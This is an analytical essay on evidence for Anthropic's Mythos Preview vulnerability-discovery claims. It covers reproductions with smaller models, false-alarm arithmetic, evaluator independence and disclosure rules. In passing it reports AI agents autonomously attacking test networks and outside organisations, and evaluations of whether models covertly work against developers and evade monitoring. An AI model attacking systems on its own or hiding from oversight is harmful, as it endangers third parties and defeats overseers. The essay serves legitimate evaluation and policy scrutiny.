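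Counting tokens also ignores their price. Anthropic had told XBOW that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model, and when XBOW compared models by estimated running cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best. Ziegler suggests that giving a cheaper model more time is often the better choice. Anthropic quoted the favourable result but not this one, which would matter more to a buyer or an attacker with a limited budget.

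Mythos Preview's judgement was mixed. It rejected false alarms better than many earlier models, but it sometimes rejected real flaws because the evidence did not meet its criteria exactly. When XBOW asked whether certain scripts were safe to run against a live site, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. It also tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings, which fits the later downgrades by contractors and maintainers.

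XBOW found that removing access to the live site hurt the model's performance more than removing the source code, even though every flaw in the set could be found from the code alone. This is the finding that suits XBOW best. It is plausible, since a model that can try an attack learns from its mistakes, but the passing rule favoured live access by requiring a demonstrated attack. XBOW's unfavourable results are easier to trust, because the company had little to gain from reporting that its supplier's newest model was expensive and sometimes unreliable.

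A single test by one company can also give a lucky or unlucky result. Tenable, a security company and another Glasswing participant, reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that the same prompt produced different numbers of issues and different severity rankings. Tenable sells conventional scanning tools and uses the variation to argue that customers still need them. Such variation is still a good reason to repeat a scan before concluding that a model can't find something.

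### Attack skill and zero-day counts

AISI's tests support the claim about autonomy better than the other three claims in Anthropic's announcement. AISI's staff gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, and AISI reports that the model carried out the attack by itself. Unlike Anthropic's account of its browser exploits, this report comes from people who could watch the whole attempt and had no product to sell.

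The tests are also good evidence that Mythos Preview was better at attacks than earlier AI models, because AISI gave the models the same network. They don't compare it with fuzzers or human teams. XBOW's benchmark is evidence that Mythos Preview finds more of the known flaws in web applications than Opus 4.6 does.

XBOW adds a little independent support for the claim that the model can find serious new flaws. After a week of trying the model on open-source software, XBOW's testers had "quite a few new vulnerabilities" to disclose. XBOW doesn't say how many there were or how severe they were.

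None of this work tests the claim of thousands of zero-days. A model could finish The Last Ones on every attempt even if 90% of its reports about Linux were false, or fail every attempt despite reading code extremely well. Anthropic blurred this difference in May, when it reported that partners had found more than ten thousand severe vulnerabilities and wrote that this "tallies with" the experience of external testers. Its first example was AISI's simulated attacks. But AISI had counted completed attacks on networks it had built, which cannot confirm a count of flaws in other people's software.

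SecurityWeek made a similar jump in *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere*. It took XBOW's results as confirmation of Anthropic's main claim, which SecurityWeek described as the ability to find considerably more vulnerabilities than any other model. XBOW found a clear improvement over Opus 4.6, but it measured this mostly on flaws that people had already found, and its cost comparison did not favour Mythos Preview.

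### Evaluators' dependence on developers

Evaluators can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. An evaluator who publishes harsh findings might lose access to the next model, and readers can't see what a cautious evaluator left out. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose their outside reviewers, had sought significant control over what those reviewers could publish because the companies feared leaks of trade secrets.

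There is some reason to think evaluators can criticise a developer without losing access. In May METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that it did not adequately support its own conclusion. Five months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access than before. A government institute such as AISI also has less to fear from criticising a developer than a small company that sells evaluations, although its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary too. These examples don't show how often other evaluators hold back, but they are evidence against the view that every published evaluation is a favour to the developer.

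In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations, Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators there "employee-like access". Both companies also signed a White House accord that included a voluntary pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture was a poor choice, however competent its staff.

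The arrangement with METR is more convincing. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators can study confidential information on the public's behalf and then share their evidence and conclusions. Other evaluators may have less freedom, since those in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need its approval to publish.

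METR soon published a report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what they can't see, but they know how much is missing. Readers of the AISI and XBOW tests don't know whether Anthropic removed anything.

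OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff some assessors speak to and can withhold information from Apollo for reasons including security and intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages.

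OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. This seems right, since assessors who need permission to talk to most employees do not have an employee's usual access.

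Staff may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

The evaluators' assignments are a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to check vulnerability claims. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four assessors at OpenAI will study questions such as whether models covertly work against their developers and whether monitoring would catch them. METR's first report from inside Anthropic was about research speed. No company has announced that an embedded evaluator will count the false alarms among its model's candidate findings or check how many zero-days the model has really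 found.

Such a check would also take more time than evaluators have sometimes had. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers got a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

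## Attempts to reproduce the results with other models

Most outsiders could not run Mythos Preview in April 2026, but they could test other models on its published examples. Such a test can show whether finding a flaw required a model of that kind, but not whether Mythos Preview found it in the way Anthropic described. If a small public model finds the same flaw under the same conditions, the flaw is poor evidence of a new level of ability, even if Anthropic's account is entirely true.

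A failed reproduction proves less than a successful one, because the experimenter may have used a bad prompt or stopped too early. But a successful one can mislead, because the experimenter already knows where the flaw is and may reveal it in the prompt.

### AISLE's test on selected functions

The best known attempt came within two days of the announcement. Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that small, cheap models had recovered "much of the same analysis" as Mythos Preview. Fort founded AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so he has a commercial interest in his conclusion that the system around a model matters more than the model. He also published full transcripts, so anyone can check what the models received.

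For the FreeBSD flaw, AISLE cut the vulnerable function out of its file and sent it to eight models, with a note that the function handles credentials from the network and that the incoming packet sets their length. Each model got one request and no tools. All eight detected that the function copies the credentials into a fixed-size buffer without checking that they fit. Six were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B. The other two were Codestral 2508 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The smallest model, GPT-OSS-20b, cost $0.11 per million tokens.

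The OpenBSD flaw was much harder for the models. It depends on a sequence number passing its maximum and wrapping round to zero. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that AISLE's prompt told the models to consider "sequence number wraparound". Even with this hint, only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw. Kimi K2 explained part of it, and Qwen3 32B described the code as robust.

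Some commentators overstated the result. *The Boy That Cried Mythos* claimed that a model with 3.6 billion active parameters "finds them too", meaning both flaws. That model, GPT-OSS-20b, found the FreeBSD flaw but none of the four elements of the OpenBSD flaw that AISLE graded.

AISLE's experiment is also weak evidence about the models' ability to develop exploits. AISLE told the models which defences were missing before they discussed how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw. When AISLE added that the attack would not fit in the available space, none proposed spreading it over several requests, as Mythos Preview had done. Some suggested other solutions, which AISLE did not try. Fort accepts that Mythos Preview may be well ahead of the small models at developing exploits.

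### The patched function

After the post appeared, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the patched FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran six models three times on each version. The models flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs, but also flagged the patched version in 12 of 18.

GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 flagged the patched function as vulnerable every time. Since they flagged this function whether or not the flaw was there, their warnings were worthless as evidence about it. The most common mistake was to argue that the length could be negative and so pass the new check, but FreeBSD stores the length as an unsigned number, which cannot be negative.

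GPT-OSS-120b gave the right answer in all six runs. This is encouraging, but the model was run on the patched function only three times, so the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate on that function extends up to 71%.

The 12 false alarms in 18 runs came from a function that differs from a vulnerable one by a single check. This is an unusually hard case, so the result does not show how often these models would flag ordinary code. But it is the right case for testing whether a model has identified the flaw, because a model that flags both versions may do so only because the code copies network data and looks dangerous.

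Critics also objected that AISLE had done the searching for the models. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the test to distinguishing a needle from a single straw. Fort had acknowledged in the original post that a real search starts from a full codebase with no hints. He argued that a good scaffold narrows the search by itself and shows the model one relevant piece of code at a time.

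This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about the selected function. A scaffold for a cheap model doesn't need to select well, because it can give the model every function in turn. But the model can then raise a false alarm about any sound function. The answer also doesn't cover the OpenBSD hint, because a general scaffold can't determine which function needs a question about wraparound.

### Scanning whole files and a whole kernel

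AISLE tested its answer with nano-analyzer, a free scanner that Fort's *System Over Model* describes as deliberately simple. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, then looks for flaws in the file. It reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds and can search the rest of the code for evidence.

AISLE ran the scanner on the full 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, without pointing to the function. Across six models, the scanner found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. In 18 runs on the patched file, it wrongly reported the flaw once. The table compares the three models that AISLE used in both tests.

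| | Function alone, vulnerable | Function alone, patched | Scanner on whole file, vulnerable | Scanner on whole file, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-120b** | Flagged 3 of 3 | Flagged 0 of 3 | Flagged 3 of 3 | Flagged 0 of 3 |
| **GPT-OSS-20b** | Flagged 3 of 3 | Flagged 3 of 3 | Flagged 2 of 3 | Flagged 0 of 3 |
| **Qwen3 32B** | Flagged 3 of 3 | Flagged 1 of 3 | Flagged 1 of 3 | Flagged 1 of 3 |

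The scanner made GPT-OSS-20b much better at telling the two versions apart, which supports Fort's view that a scaffold can supply reliability the model lacks. However, the test on the patched file seems to count only a report of this particular flaw as a mistake, so false alarms about the rest of the file would not lower the scanner's score.

AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE's staff used coding assistants to help examine the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Fort writes that "a number of these" were real but doesn't say how many. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one bug. AISLE also privately reported a memory error about 26 years old, but FreeBSD's security team had not yet settled its severity. Running the models for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD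 and all the tests cost under $100, excluding staff time.

This is good evidence that a very cheap model can find unknown bugs in a mature kernel, but weaker evidence that AISLE would have found Anthropic's flaw. Fort reasons that because the scanner treats each file separately, it would find the flaw in any directory containing the file. But he doesn't report whether the flaw would have ranked among the 30 to 40 findings that anyone read. He also doesn't report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw, and the scanner reliably caught only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's main system had found earlier.

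clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* comes closer to answering that question. Its author, who teaches a course on such methods, ran nano-analyzer on the roughly 50 files of FreeBSD's remote procedure call code. All the runs together cost about $12.

| | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-20b |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidates** | 157 | 173 |
| **Left after the scanner's review** | 30 | 21 |
| **Left after clearbluejar's extra filter** | 5 | 4 |
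| **Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw in the first run** | Lost during the scan | Lost during the review |
| **The same flaw when repeating that stage** | Found in 17 of 17 scans | Kept in 11 of 14 reviews |

In its first run, Gemma dismissed the flaw, citing a length check that the code does not contain. GPT-OSS-20b rated the flaw as real in one review round and gave an uncertain verdict in the other two. Repeat runs show that both failures were partly due to chance.

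The false alarms were more persistent. clearbluejar checked all 30 of Gemma's surviving findings against the source code and found one real defect, an unrelated deadlock, so precision was about 3%. With the same number of findings per line of code, a scan of the whole kernel would leave about 11,000 to read. AISLE's kernel scan left only hundreds, so the number of false alarms must vary greatly with the model, the settings or the code.

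In the extra filter, the model traces whether an attacker could reach the suspect code. The filter kept the FreeBSD flaw in all five trials when clearbluejar supplied that finding separately. But clearbluejar describes the five findings left from Gemma's list as reachable code that already limits the input, so the filter may have removed the one real defect along with the false alarms. Because clearbluejar designed the filter after seeing these false alarms, it also needs a test on code from another project.

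Tests with larger models have produced conflicting results. For *Needles and haystacks*, the code-scanning company Semgrep ran five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight times each, asking them simply to find the vulnerability in the file. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, none identified the FreeBSD or OpenBSD flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the relevant function. But Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Opus 4.6 found both flaws in three of three runs. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD flaw.

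The most likely explanation is that Vidoc forced the models to cover the whole file. It had the model divide the file into chunks and sent a separate agent to each. The FreeBSD file became 42 chunks, one of which was exactly the vulnerable function. A single agent searching a whole file can spend its effort on other parts of the code. PentesterLab (2026) describes a similar pattern in Eddie Zhang's test on a then-unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a network management program. An autonomous agent missed the flaw after almost 12 hours, and frontier models found it inconsistently. A local model that went through the code file by file found it every time.

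Vidoc Security, which also sells a scanning product, reports no results on patched code and no count of false alarms from the other 41 chunks, so its success rates measure only recall. It says scanning one file costs under $30. At that upper limit, scanning all 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel would cost about $1 million, so anyone using this method would have to choose files carefully.

Vidoc's failures may be better evidence of Mythos Preview's ability than its successes. In three runs each, neither model fully identified the FFmpeg flaw or a certificate flaw in wolfSSL. Vidoc had already chosen the right file, so searching more of the code would not have helped much. A stronger model seems most likely to matter for flaws like these, though three runs are too few to rule out that the older models could find them.

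### Provos and the search for new flaws

Niels Provos added the code containing the OpenBSD flaw in November 1998. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, he describes running an early version of IronCurtain, his open-source scaffold, on that code. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code but produced no proof of concept. Provos then guided Opus 4.6 by hand until it found an input that crashed a running system.

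So older public models can understand and demonstrate this flaw. This doesn't show that they could have discovered it themselves, because Provos chose the target, knew the answer and helped with the demonstration.

His new findings are better evidence of discovery, because nobody could have hinted at answers that were not yet known. IronCurtain found previously unreported vulnerabilities and significant bugs in four widely used projects. In one library, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old memory-allocation error and built a test that confirmed it. Provos himself later analyzed how dangerous the error was, working with the stronger Opus 4.7. He is withholding the projects' names until the maintainers finish their work, so for now his claim is as hard to check as most of Anthropic's.

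Searching one codebase cost $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. Provos doesn't say how many searches found nothing, so the cost per discovery could be much higher. The "any model" in his title is an exaggeration, because a smaller Qwen model could not run the workflow.

The SANS Institute cites a case that is easier to check. *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* used a mid-tier open-weight model in a purpose-built scaffold to find ten zero-days in Chrome. They include two critical sandbox escapes that Google confirmed, CVE-2026-5280 and CVE-2026-6297. This weakens the claim that only a model like Mythos Preview can find serious browser flaws, but it doesn't show that the open-weight model finds as many or finds them as easily.

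### The arithmetic of rare flaws

False alarms matter more when flaws are rarer. In a program with 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, a tool with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of about 15%. If only 10 are vulnerable, the tool flags 9 of them and about 500 of the other 9,990, so its precision falls to 9 / 509, or 1.8%. If each alarm takes an hour to check, a reviewer then spends about 57 hours for each real flaw found.

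The same calculation in terms of odds shows which number has to improve. Before the scan, the odds that a given function is vulnerable are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. An alarm multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false positive rate:

0.90 / 0.05 = 18

The odds after an alarm are therefore 18 to 999, or about 1 to 55. Perfect recall would raise the multiplier only from 18 to 20, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to 180. In AISLE's test of bare prompts on the FreeBSD function, the six models together flagged the vulnerable version in 100% of runs and the patched version in 67%, which gives a multiplier of 1.5.

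A second check can make the output usable only if it is very strict. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real findings, or about 8 of the 9.

| Precision wanted | False alarms the check may let through | Share of the 500 false alarms it must reject |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 8 | 98.4% |
| **80%** | 2 | 99.6% |
| **90%** | 1 | 99.8% |

Clearbluejar's filter dropped 25 of Gemma's 30 findings, or 83%. If it rejected the same share of these 500 false alarms and kept every real flaw, about 83 false alarms would remain and precision would reach only about 10%.

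A model's false alarms tend to repeat from one run to the next, so running it again may not remove them. Three of AISLE's models flagged the patched FreeBSD function in every run, so a vote among repeated runs would have confirmed the error. If the mistakes were independent between runs, requiring three alarms in a row would leave about 7 real flaws and one false alarm.

A better second check uses a different kind of evidence, such as whether an input crashes the software. Provos argues that defenders should require this for every finding. This check would remove most false alarms about memory errors, but the reviewer has to control the test environment. The security company Praetorian describes a model that triggered a flaw only by altering the kernel's source code, because no ordinary program could reach the flaw.

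The check also discards some real flaws. Semgrep warns that keeping only findings with working exploits loses any vulnerability the model fails to exploit. In one of Provos's cases, the test environment had too little memory, which at first hid a real flaw.

Reviewers can also do what AISLE did and read only the highest-ranked findings. That keeps the workload small, but it works only if findings with higher confidence scores are more likely to be real, and it misses every real flaw further down the list.

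### A fair comparison

A fair test of whether these discoveries need Mythos Preview would have the following features.

- **Same code.** Every tool searches the same version, from before the fixes, without internet access. The flaws should have become public only after the models' training data ended.
- **Whole repository.** Nobody selects a file or function or adds a hint about the kind of flaw.
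- **Equal budget.** Each tool gets the same amount of money, including failed runs, and the same number of hours of human review. A cheap model can spend its budget on many more attempts.
- **Patched controls.** Each tool also searches a copy with the known flaws fixed, without knowing which copy it has. Anthropic did something related in a test on Firefox patches, where it gave the models one build from before each fix and one from after it. In the fair test, the models should not see the pair.
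- **Blind grading.** The graders don't know which tool wrote a report. Somebody should put the reports into a common format first, since a model's style can give it away.
- **Conventional baselines.** A static analyser such as CodeQL and a fuzzer search the same code under the same budget.

The known flaws should also come from several finders. All the reproductions of Anthropic's examples used flaws that Mythos Preview had already found, so it had a perfect score by definition and the tests could only show what other models miss.

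The reproduction attempts also used very few flaws. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 60% recall, a simple comparison of two tools would need about 32 flaws per tool. Running a model many times on the FreeBSD flaw cannot make up for the small sample, because it gives no information about other kinds of flaw.

To test Fort's claim that the system matters more than the model, the experimenters should also run Mythos Preview and a cheap model each in both Anthropic's scaffold and AISLE's. If changing the scaffold altered the results much more than changing the model did, Fort would be right. AISLE's experiments can't settle this because they don't include Mythos Preview.

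No published test appears to meet all these conditions, though a few meet some of them. Cloudflare, which had access to Mythos Preview, ran other frontier models through the same scaffold. The other models found "a fair number" of the same bugs but usually failed to combine them into a working attack. This suggests that Mythos Preview's advantage is larger in exploiting flaws than in finding them, but Cloudflare doesn't report how many bugs each model found or how many false alarms it produced.

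Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranks Mythos 15th of 17 configurations on recall for one class of flaw, in which a web application lets a user open somebody else's records by changing an identifier. An open-weight model costing $4.29 a run beat it on both precision and recall. These results should not count for much, because a language model graded Mythos while a fixed matching rule graded the others. Mythos also ran inside a product set up to look for many classes of flaw, not just this one.

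In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort says that AISLE's full system found six more vulnerabilities in curl, all with CVE numbers, after the May scan with Mythos Preview and the resulting fix. If the six were already in the code in May, that scan missed them. But AISLE had been scanning curl since mid-2025, and neither side's budget is public, so this comparison can't show which tool is better.

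In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort also counts three CVEs for each company in one FreeBSD release cycle. He notes that both may have findings that are still secret. These counts depend on each company's tools, but also on how many people it assigned to FreeBSD and how quickly it reported its findings.

A proper comparison would not be very expensive. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. With the same budget for each, testing the four combinations of model and scaffold and the two conventional tools on one codebase would cost at most $120,000, not counting the patched controls and the graders' time. That is slightly more than Anthropic spent running the model for each of its two cryptographic attacks.

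## Disclosure rules and what they let outsiders check

Disclosure rules protect the details of a flaw, such as where it is in the code and how to trigger it. Most of the figures critics have asked for, such as a false alarm rate or a count of failed runs, contain no such details, so a developer could publish them while keeping every flaw secret.

Anthropic already publishes totals for flaws that are still secret. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. To judge that estimate, a reader would need to know how many partners answered, how Anthropic chose them and what they counted as "verified". Publishing those facts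 would be no more dangerous than publishing the total.

### Deadlines at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Project Zero, Google's team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, both changed their disclosure rules in November 2026. The table combines terms from Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* and Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

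| | Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | Anthropic, reports made from 2027 | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline** | 90 days | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| **Extra time** | 14 days on request, more in unusual cases | 14 days on request, more in unusual cases | None, apart from rare exceptions for hardware |
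| **Wait after a patch** | 45 days | 30 days | None |
| **Flaw already under attack** | 7 days | 7 days | Separate Google policy |

Both companies argue that AI has made secrecy less useful, because if one model can find a flaw, an attacker's model may find it too before the maintainer fixes it. Project Zero says it now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it used to find a few a year, and it assumes that attackers can turn a patch into a working attack immediately. If the companies are right, a developer has a weaker case for long secrecy than Carlini and colleagues had in April, though flaws that only the strongest models can find may still stay hidden for a while.

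Anthropic's disclosure policy makes it hard to predict when details of a vulnerability will be released. Garrity complained in June that two of its clauses contradicted each other. Under one, Anthropic aimed to share details with defenders after 90 days or when a patch came out, "whichever comes first". Under the other, it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

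The two clauses are compatible if "details" means a short warning and "full technical details" means everything needed to reproduce the flaw. The 135-day limit that Carlini and colleagues gave in April also fits this reading, since it is 90 days plus 45. But Anthropic never defines the two terms, and the new policy keeps both clauses with shorter periods. If a maintainer patches a serious flaw 20 days after the report, defenders should get the details on day 20 and the full technical details on day 50. If there is still no patch on day 30, the wait after a patch hasn't started, and the policy doesn't make clear whether Anthropic will then publish only a warning or the full technical details, which outsiders need to check a claim.

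Severity ratings also make the disclosure date less certain. Anthropic usually defers to the maintainer on severity, so a maintainer who lowers a rating from high to medium would apparently gain 15 days. Maintainers have often lowered Claude's ratings. Project Zero ignores severity when it sets dates, because severity affects how much harm an attack would do but not how likely attackers are to find the flaw.

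The new policy also excludes findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By November, the outside firms had not checked 63% of the reports Anthropic had sent to maintainers. If reports like these fall outside the policy from January, they will have no publication deadline, even though outsiders know the least about their false alarm rate.

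A shorter deadline also doesn't help with candidates that Anthropic hasn't yet reported, because the deadline is counted from the date of the report. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace up to then. Cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 makes little difference to a finding that waits a year to be reported.

Anthropic announced on 16 November that it was giving software maintainers another 30 days before it publishes, on its dashboard, high- and critical-severity bugs whose reports are already late. The extension should end around mid-December. Many of the older entries in Anthropic's ledger are still sealed, so outsiders will then be able to see whether it publishes serious flaws that nobody has fixed.

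Glasswing's partners were under a stricter rule at first. Quartz (2026) reports that they had to keep their findings inside the programme until Anthropic relaxed the policy in May. Anthropic said the partners had pushed for confidentiality, partly because they feared that publicity would make them targets. They can now share findings with maintainers, industry groups and the public if they follow responsible disclosure. In the first weeks after the announcement, however, a partner that disagreed with Anthropic's account could not have published its findings. This weakens Mowshowitz's argument that a false claim would quickly have backfired.

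### Google's early notices

Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor (Willis, 2025). The notice gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Project Zero introduced the practice to speed up fixes that have to pass through several companies. A chip maker may patch a driver long before the phone makers that use it send the patch to their customers, and an early notice lets the phone makers know to expect one.

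Google also applies the practice to Big Sleep, Google DeepMind and Project Zero's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, and lists its reports on a separate public tracker. Of the practices compared here, this is the most useful for checking an AI developer's claims, because Google commits publicly to each report before the vendor has judged it and so can't quietly omit those the vendor rejects. Anthropic's ledger, by contrast, hides the project's name until the disclosure window closes.

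On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's tracker, *Reporting Transparency* (2026), listed 107 reports from that year. Vendors had closed 57, 44 were open and not yet due, and six had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix. Anyone can count these notices, calculate how long each vendor took and check later whether Google published what it had promised.

Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that notices with no severity rating could cause needless panic, and that Google benefits when customers lose confidence in its competitors' products. The tracker gives some support to the second worry, since 33 of the 44 open reports concern Apple. But five of the six overdue reports concern Google's own Pixel phones and Android, and three of those date from March, so Google is evidently not hiding its own late fixes.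 It could still favour itself when choosing which products to search, which the tracker can't show.

An early notice also doesn't show how many candidates Google's staff rejected before sending a report. Outsiders could use Big Sleep's tracker to estimate how often vendors accept its reports, but not how often the AI is right before people check its work.

Google Project Zero's new deadline is simpler than the old one but doesn't always give outsiders the details sooner. Under the *90+30 policy*, which applied until November, the team published the details 30 days after a patch, so a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77. The same flaw now becomes public on day 90, unless the vendor asks for an earlier date. Vendors closed 33 of the 57 reports in less than 60 days, and all 33 would become public later under the new rule. This delay disappears when the deadline falls to 30 days.

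Project Zero's publication date no longer depends on whether a flaw has been fixed, so an outsider can work it out from the first notice. The team will still record whether there is a fix. Previously, it often had to argue with vendors about whether a bug counted as fixed, especially when the code wasn't public. Help Net Security quotes Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero as saying that decisions which need a vendor's agreement are "quickly becoming unmanageable".

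Another Project Zero rule is a working precedent for publishing the rejected reports in Anthropic's ledger. According to Google Project Zero (2019), an FAQ last updated in July 2025, when a vendor decides not to fix a reported flaw, the team publishes the report along with its own assessment of the vendor's response. The team reasons that if the vendor is right, the report describes an ordinary bug and there is no reason to withhold it.

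According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will also automatically publish reports from outsiders that are submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earn a reward of $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. These will be useful examples of serious flaws, including some that AI tools found. Outsiders can't use them to estimate precision, because reports that earned nothing stay private.

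### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI announced its rules for disclosing flaws in other people's software in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), arguing that such rules would become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws in open-source and commercial software, including those found by AI agents. At launch, the policy left disclosure timelines open-ended by default.

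An open-ended timeline gives maintainers the months they may need for a difficult fix, but it gives outsiders no date on which to expect evidence. If such a rule covered GPT-6 Astra's zero-days, OpenAI could keep the details of the model's attacks on a browser and an operating system secret for as long as the vendors took to fix the flaws, without breaking any promise.

### What frontier AI laws require

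Several laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) also let developers withhold safety information. These laws cover safety plans and risk assessments rather than vulnerability reports, but they show how a legislature can let developers keep information secret without leaving the decision entirely to them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from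 using their models internally.

The duty to give a reason would be valuable if it applied to claims about vulnerabilities, because Anthropic would have to justify each missing figure separately instead of giving one explanation for all of them that applies only to the unpatched flaws.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In the comments on *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a reader called BCS suggested a similar rule, modelled on truth in advertising, under which a company that published selected facts would share responsibility if people drew wrong conclusions in its favour. The Californian rule is narrower. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the law excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. An inflated count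 of medium-severity flaws would probably not break the rule.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, had a stronger rule about records. It required developers to keep enough information about their tests for a third party to repeat them, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The attorney general could ask to see the developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The original rule on test records is still worth copying for cyber claims, since it would force developers to keep the run counts, prompts and failures that an auditor would need.

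Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, but how much they would help depends on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan could approve everything without looking at the count of zero-days.

In the European Union, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories assess several severe risks, including that a model will help people carry out cyberattacks, and report the results to the EU's AI Office. They have to keep their documentation for ten years. The public gets a summary at most, and a developer can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office is therefore in a much better position than the public to ask how a developer arrived at its numbers, but the public would have to trust the Office to do so.

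### What could be released, and to whom

The table below lists the evidence that would be most useful to outsiders, with suggestions for who could safely see it before the flaws are patched.

| Item | Claim it tests | Harm of early release | Who could see it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidate count, without duplicates** | The model finds flaws in large numbers | None beyond that of the totals already published | The public |
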